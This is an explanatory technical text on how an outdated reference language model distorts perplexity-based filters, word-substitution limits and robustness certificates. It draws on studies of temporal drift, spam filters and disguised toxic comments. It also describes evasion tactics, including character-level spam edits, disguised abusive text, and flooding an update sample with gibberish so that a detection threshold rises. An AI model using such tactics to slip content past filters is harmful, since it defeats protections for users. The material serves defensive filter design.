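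According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a model's release date often differs considerably from the cut-off date of its training text, and one model can have several partial cut-off dates from different phases of training. Anyone who uses a model as a reference may therefore have to measure how old its training text is instead of relying on the release date.

### How an old model changes the score

Let p be the distribution of the text that people write now, and q the distribution that the reference model learned. The average negative log-likelihood of current text under the model is

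E_p[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

This follows from writing −log q(x) as −log p(x) + log(p(x)/q(x)) and averaging each part over current text. The first average is the entropy H(p), which measures how unpredictable current text is even to a perfect model. The second is the KL divergence, the amount added by using q instead of p. It is never negative, and it usually grows as people's writing becomes less like the model's training text.

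Suppose the sentence "Call me on …" can end only in "Skype" or "Zoom", and the reference model learned from text in which 90% of the endings were "Skype". The table shows, in nats, what happens as usage changes.

| Endings in current text | Entropy | Divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Skype, 10% Zoom | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 50% Skype, 50% Zoom | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 10% Skype, 90% Zoom | 0.325 | 1.758 | 2.083 |
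| 100% Skype | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

In the last row, the average score is lower than at the start, although the model no longer matches current text. A change in the score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is out of date. To isolate the divergence, researchers have to compare the old model with one trained on current text.

### How fast perplexity changes

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, made this comparison with two language models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in September 2017. The other's included text from 2018 and 2019, the same period as the test documents.

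| Test documents | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (a larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The difference grew over the two years, fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The 16% is partly a result of the design, because over a third of the up-to-date model's training text in that collection came from the test period, compared with 6% for WMT. A 60% larger model had lower perplexity throughout but went out of date just as quickly, and by the end of 2019 the smaller up-to-date model did better than the larger one.

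Errors on a few words are much larger than these averages. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that had become much more common in the test period, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on their first mention in a document was 695, compared with 22 for all words. On the second mention it fell to 76, provided the first was still within the model's context. The first mention of a name is hard for any model to predict, but updating the older model on incoming news cut first-mention perplexity from 695 to 357, so the model's age must explain a good part of the problem.

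The change was faster on social media. Loureiro and colleagues updated a version of RoBERTa with new tweets every three months. The model from early 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.52 on tweets from its own quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021, a rise of almost 14%. The model from the end of 2021 scored 4.46 on those later tweets, so nearly all of the rise came from the older model's age rather than from tweets becoming harder to predict. The newer model had also seen more tweets, which may have given it a small advantage.

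*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that food reviews changed much more slowly than tweets. Research on adversarial text relies heavily on reviews, but a naturalness limit that still works on old restaurant reviews may already fail on current posts about politics.

Newer measurements confirm the pattern on web text in general. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They then measured

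excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on the same text

The entropy of the text cancels out, so the result is close to the KL divergence if the second model fits its own year well. The result grew steadily with the gap between the years, and was larger when the model was older than the text than when it was newer.

Part of this change comes from how people collect web text rather than how they write. The sharpest yearly change came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, decided to cover more websites. Thomas and colleagues also found that the shift over time within one collection could be as large as the difference between two collections. An old reference is therefore hard to tell apart in practice from a reference from another kind of text.

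The same study found that web documents became longer and easier to compress, including with GPT-2. An old model's scores on ordinary web text may therefore fall over the years, as in the last row of the Skype example. The estimated share of AI-written text also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Such text tends to have low perplexity, but web documents had started becoming easier to compress long before that release.

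### A fixed threshold under a shifted score

Suppose a filter scores each text by its average negative log-likelihood per token, and the scores of ordinary texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.0 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. For a false positive rate of 1%, the operator therefore sets the cut-off at

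4.0 + 2.326 × 0.5 = 5.163

If the scores shift and the cut-off stays in place, the false positive rate changes.

| Mean of ordinary texts | Standard deviation | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 4.8 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6% |

A rise of 0.2 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.2, or 1.22. This is a little more than the rise after two years of ageing in Lazaridou and colleagues' tests, where the increases correspond to between 0.06 and 0.15 nats per word. Those smaller increases would raise the false positive rate from 1% to between 1.4% and 2.1%, which many operators could tolerate.

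A rise of 0.8 nats more than doubles perplexity. The passing of two years is unlikely to cause this on its own, but a change in the kind of text can. In Wang, Deng and colleagues' tests, for example, average perplexity roughly quadrupled when they removed the punctuation from Wikipedia texts. Applying a threshold set on formal email to chat messages is probably riskier than using a threshold that is two years old.

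Short messages about new subjects are an exception. The perplexity of 695 for the first mention of a new word corresponds to 6.5 nats, compared with 3.1 for an average word. In a ten-word message, one such word raises the average by 0.34 nats. If each word is one token, the filter would flag about 5% of these messages instead of 1%.

When the scores of ordinary texts fall, the filter raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer altered texts. Suppose an attack adds 1.0 nat to a text's average score, and the filter originally catches 37% of the altered texts. If the mean for ordinary texts falls to 3.8 and the attack still adds 1.0 nat, the filter catches only 23%.

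### A relative limit with an old model

Jia and colleagues' likelihood rule compares a changed text with its original, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. The rule fails when the model is out of date for only the original word or only its replacement.

The table applies the rule with δ = 5 to two substitutions. The scores are illustrative log-probabilities for the original word and its substitute. For simplicity, the probabilities of the surrounding words don't change.

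| Substitution | Scores today | Drop today | Scores under the old model | Drop under the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skype" to "Zoom" | −9 and −10 | 1, allowed | −9 and −17 | 8, excluded |
| "Zoom" to "soar" | −9 and −20 | 11, excluded | −18 and −20 | 2, allowed |

"Call me on Zoom" is normal English, but the old model excludes it because the word was rare in its training text. If the classifier fails on that sentence, the test misses the failure and overstates the classifier's robustness. A synonym table that contains only the older verb "zoom" could also change the sentence to "Call me on soar". This makes no sense, but the rule accepts it because the old model gives the original sentence a very low score too. If the classifier fails on it, the test counts an invalid example as a successful attack and understates the classifier's robustness.

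Both errors follow from one formula. Let a(w) be the amount by which the old model's score for a word w falls short of a current model's. For an original word x and a substitute w, the old model allows the change if

drop today ≤ δ + a(x) − a(w)

Old reference data therefore turns the single δ into a different limit for each pair of words. In the first substitution, the effective limit is 5 − 7 = −2, which excludes even a substitute as likely as the original. In the second, it is 5 + 9 = 14.

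An old synonym table makes the first error more likely. If the table has no entry for "Zoom" as the name of a service, the attack never proposes it, so the language model never scores it. Replacing only the language model would not add the missing candidate.

The examples for fixed and relative limits are calculated from chosen numbers, not measurements. Existing models could be used to measure the effects. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve English models whose training text ends in different years between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could apply the same limit to recent texts with each model, then ask people to judge the substitutions that meet the limit under some models but not others.

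### What happens to a certificate

If an old model wrongly excludes natural substitutes from the allowed set, the certificate does not apply to texts that contain them. Suppose ten positions in a review have four allowed substitutes each, which gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, versions including the original. If each position should have had one more substitute, the correct number is 6^10, or about 60 million, and the certificate covers only about 16% of the versions it should.

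Wrongly admitted substitutes have the opposite effect. The certificate remains valid for all the natural versions of the text, but the proof may fail because of a nonsensical one. An old model can make both errors at once, so certified accuracy measured with it could be higher or lower than with a current model.

Jia and colleagues trained against the whole synonym table and applied the likelihood rule only in testing, so they could switch to a newer language model without retraining the network. They would only have to rescore the substitutes and recheck the certificates. They could also certify against the whole table without the rule, which would probably lower certified accuracy but would keep the result valid whatever the language model. A new synonym table, however, would introduce substitutes that the network was not trained on.

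Certificates based on edit distance don't use reference data, so their allowed sets never go out of date. The classifier still can, and a guarantee that its label won't change is of little use if the label is wrong.

### Filters that resist edits but miss newer messages

Salman, Basta and colleagues (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, tested how well text-message spam filters handle edited messages and the passage of time. For the first test, they trained Mixtral, an open language model, on messages collected between 2012 and 2023. It misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary messages and fewer than 2% of spam. They then altered 300 spam messages with typos, extra spaces, synonyms, look-alike letters and invisible characters. The model caught between 97.4% and 100% of them, depending on the change.

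These edits were mild. The visible ones changed at most one character in each of the common spam words or replaced the word, and they left links and phone numbers alone. A filter that calls everything spam would also do well on a test that contains only spam. Llama 2 caught at least 94.9% of the altered messages without training for the task, but it wrongly flagged 53% of legitimate ones. The trained Mixtral model flagged only about 1% of legitimate messages, so its resistance to the edits didn't come from calling nearly everything spam.

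For the second test, Salman and colleagues trained another copy of Mixtral only on a public collection released in 2012 and tested it on messages from 2020 to 2023.

| Filter trained on the old collection | Accuracy on old messages | Accuracy on newer messages | Newer spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.7% | 53.5% | 7.2% |
| Random forest | 100.0% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral | Not reported | 90.4% | 81.1% |
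| Mixtral with five recent spam examples in its instructions | Not reported | 96.2% | 92.8% |

The accuracy of all five older types of filter in the study fell from at least 99% to between 53% and 64% on the newer messages. (Two of them have identical figures in every column, which suggests a copying error.) Half of the newer messages were spam, so these filters did little better than guessing. They let spam through but flagged hardly any legitimate messages. The old and new messages also came from different sources, so time may not explain the whole drop.

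Mixtral held up far better on newer spam, but it still missed almost one in five messages without any adversarial edits. Attack success rates on altered copies of old messages are therefore a poor guide to how much new spam a filter will miss.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) found in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* that classifiers built on pretrained language models didn't always get worse over time, though training on more recent data always helped. They also cite earlier work in which large changes in perplexity made little difference to a classifier's accuracy. A naturalness limit can therefore go out of date while the classifier being tested still works well.

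People also change how they disguise abusive comments. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) made nine altered versions of a set of online comments, using changes such as repeated letters, look-alike characters, abbreviations and distracting text. Nine existing toxicity detectors lost 14% to 36% of their accuracy on average. A detector trained on one kind of change did well on that kind but often did no better than guessing on others.

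Kang and colleagues then trained a detector on the nine kinds one after another. When they simply continued the training at each step, the final average accuracy was 78.3%, because the detector partly forgot the earlier kinds. Their system, ContiGuard, reached 86.5%. It uses a large language model to suggest what a disguised comment might mean, trains the detector to ignore features that don't help separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and keeps some examples of each earlier disguise. Without the language model's suggestions, its accuracy was 82.0%.

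This test imitates change over time by presenting fixed kinds of disguise in sequence, so it doesn't include commenters reacting to the detector. Training on all nine kinds at once gave 85.9%, almost as good as ContiGuard. Updating in steps is useful because an operator can't collect examples of a disguise before anybody has used it. On a separate collection of disguises written by real people, ContiGuard did better when trained on 20% to 60% of the artificial examples than on all of them. Kang and colleagues attribute this to people making milder changes than the artificial ones.

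### Recalibrating the threshold

The easiest remedy is to reset the threshold using recent ordinary texts. If their mean score has risen to 4.8, a threshold of 5.963 restores the false positive rate to 1%. If the scores of altered texts have risen by the same amount, the filter catches as many of them as before.

Recent texts are a better basis for a threshold than an average over many years. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict how accurate 19 language models would be on later parts of 12 collections of dated texts. Their average prediction error was about a third lower when they used only the most recent year's result than when they averaged all earlier years. They predicted accuracy rather than perplexity, but the scores used to set a threshold also drift.

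The operator needs a way to notice when recalibration is due. *Online detection and infographic explanation of spam reviews with data drift adaptation* (de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares word frequencies in an older and a more recent set of reviews. It retrains the filter if a statistical test finds a difference and accuracy has also changed by at least five percentage points. The second condition is useful because, with enough text, a statistical test will detect even trivial changes in wording.

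A perplexity filter's false positive rate could serve as the signal. If the target rate is 1%, about ten of 1,000 hand-checked ordinary messages should exceed the cut-off. Fourteen could easily be due to chance, but 27 would almost certainly mean that the scores had shifted.

A single threshold can still be unfair to some writers. Suppose half of all ordinary emails are now AI-written and average 3.0 nats, while the rest still average 4.0. A threshold that flags 1% of all ordinary emails would flag about 2% of those written by people and almost none of those written by AI. Separate thresholds for different kinds of text would help, but they would require a way to tell which kind each email is.

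Recalibration can't correct errors about individual words. In the Skype and Zoom example, δ would have to be at least 8 for the old model to allow the good substitution and below 2 for it to exclude the bad one, so no single value works.

### Updating the model and using several references

Correcting word-level errors requires a model trained on text that contains the new words. Frequent small updates can be enough. Each of Loureiro and colleagues' quarterly updates used only 4.2 million tweets, and the final model still did well on tweets from early 2020. But Lazaridou and colleagues found that their updated model got worse on older text.

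Mixing old text into each update reduces forgetting. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models through 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. With suitable training settings and a fixed share of older text, the updated models nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation. The best share of old text depended on the subject. Old text helped on mathematics but could make the models worse on fast-changing subjects such as programming questions.

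Training on more years of text does not always produce a better model. Thomas and colleagues compared training on all available years with training on the last five. For general web text and medical abstracts, training on the last five years usually gave lower perplexity on the following year's text. For scientific papers, neither choice had a clear advantage. Testing both models on the latest year's text identified the better one 97% of the time, but for web text, testing on five-year-old data did so only 51% of the time.

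Each update also changes the scale of the scores, so the operator has to recalibrate the threshold. Researchers who update their reference model cannot compare new results directly with earlier ones unless they report scores from both models.

Another option is to keep several reference models from different years and sources. For a certificate, it is safer to allow a substitution if any model accepts it, because the allowed set then misses fewer natural texts. The classifier must then also resist some nonsense, such as "Call me on soar". For an attack that has to produce good examples, it is safer to require every model to accept the substitution, although this would exclude "Call me on Zoom".

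A filter that flags a text only if all its models assign it a low probability would raise fewer false alarms about new words. It would also be easier to evade, since the attacker would need a high enough probability from only one of the models.

Updating the reference model doesn't update the classifier's labels. In Luu and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained to recognise politicians' parties from their 2015 tweets scored 48.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2020. Updating its underlying language model with text from 2020 raised the score only to 50.8, while training the classifier on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. The balance between the parties' tweets had also reversed, which a language model can't learn from unlabelled text.

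New labels are expensive, so Agarwal and Nenkova had an existing classifier label recent texts and trained a new one on the results. This consistently improved accuracy. In a spam filter, this method would carry an extra risk, because any spam that evades the old classifier would enter the training data labeled as legitimate email.

### When attackers influence the new data

Spam differs from most other text because, as Agarwal and Nenkova note, its language changes partly in response to filters. An operator who updates a filter using incoming messages therefore lets attackers influence the next version, whether or not they intend to.

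Suppose the operator resets the 1% cut-off using a sample of recent messages without removing the attacks. If 0.9% of the sample is gibberish that scores higher than any ordinary message, the gibberish makes up nearly all of the top 1%, and the cut-off rises from 5.163 to about 5.54. For a subtler attack that adds 1.0 nat to the average score, the share caught falls from 37% to 14%.

Checking the sample by hand prevents this. So does sampling only from trusted senders, though their messages may not represent everyone else's. Limiting how much any one source can contribute also helps. Loureiro and colleagues removed near-duplicates and all tweets from the most active 1% of users before training. They did this to exclude bots, but it would also reduce the effect of a flood of similar messages. An attacker with many accounts and a language model to vary the wording could get around both steps.

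An update can also undo a classifier's resistance to attacks, even if the new data is clean. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of malicious Android apps that had gone through adversarial training. Ordinary updates restored the accuracy lost over time but made the detectors easier to evade. Updates that included adversarial training preserved both accuracy and resistance. Apps are very different from text, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but operators of text filters have the same reason to repeat the attack tests after every update.
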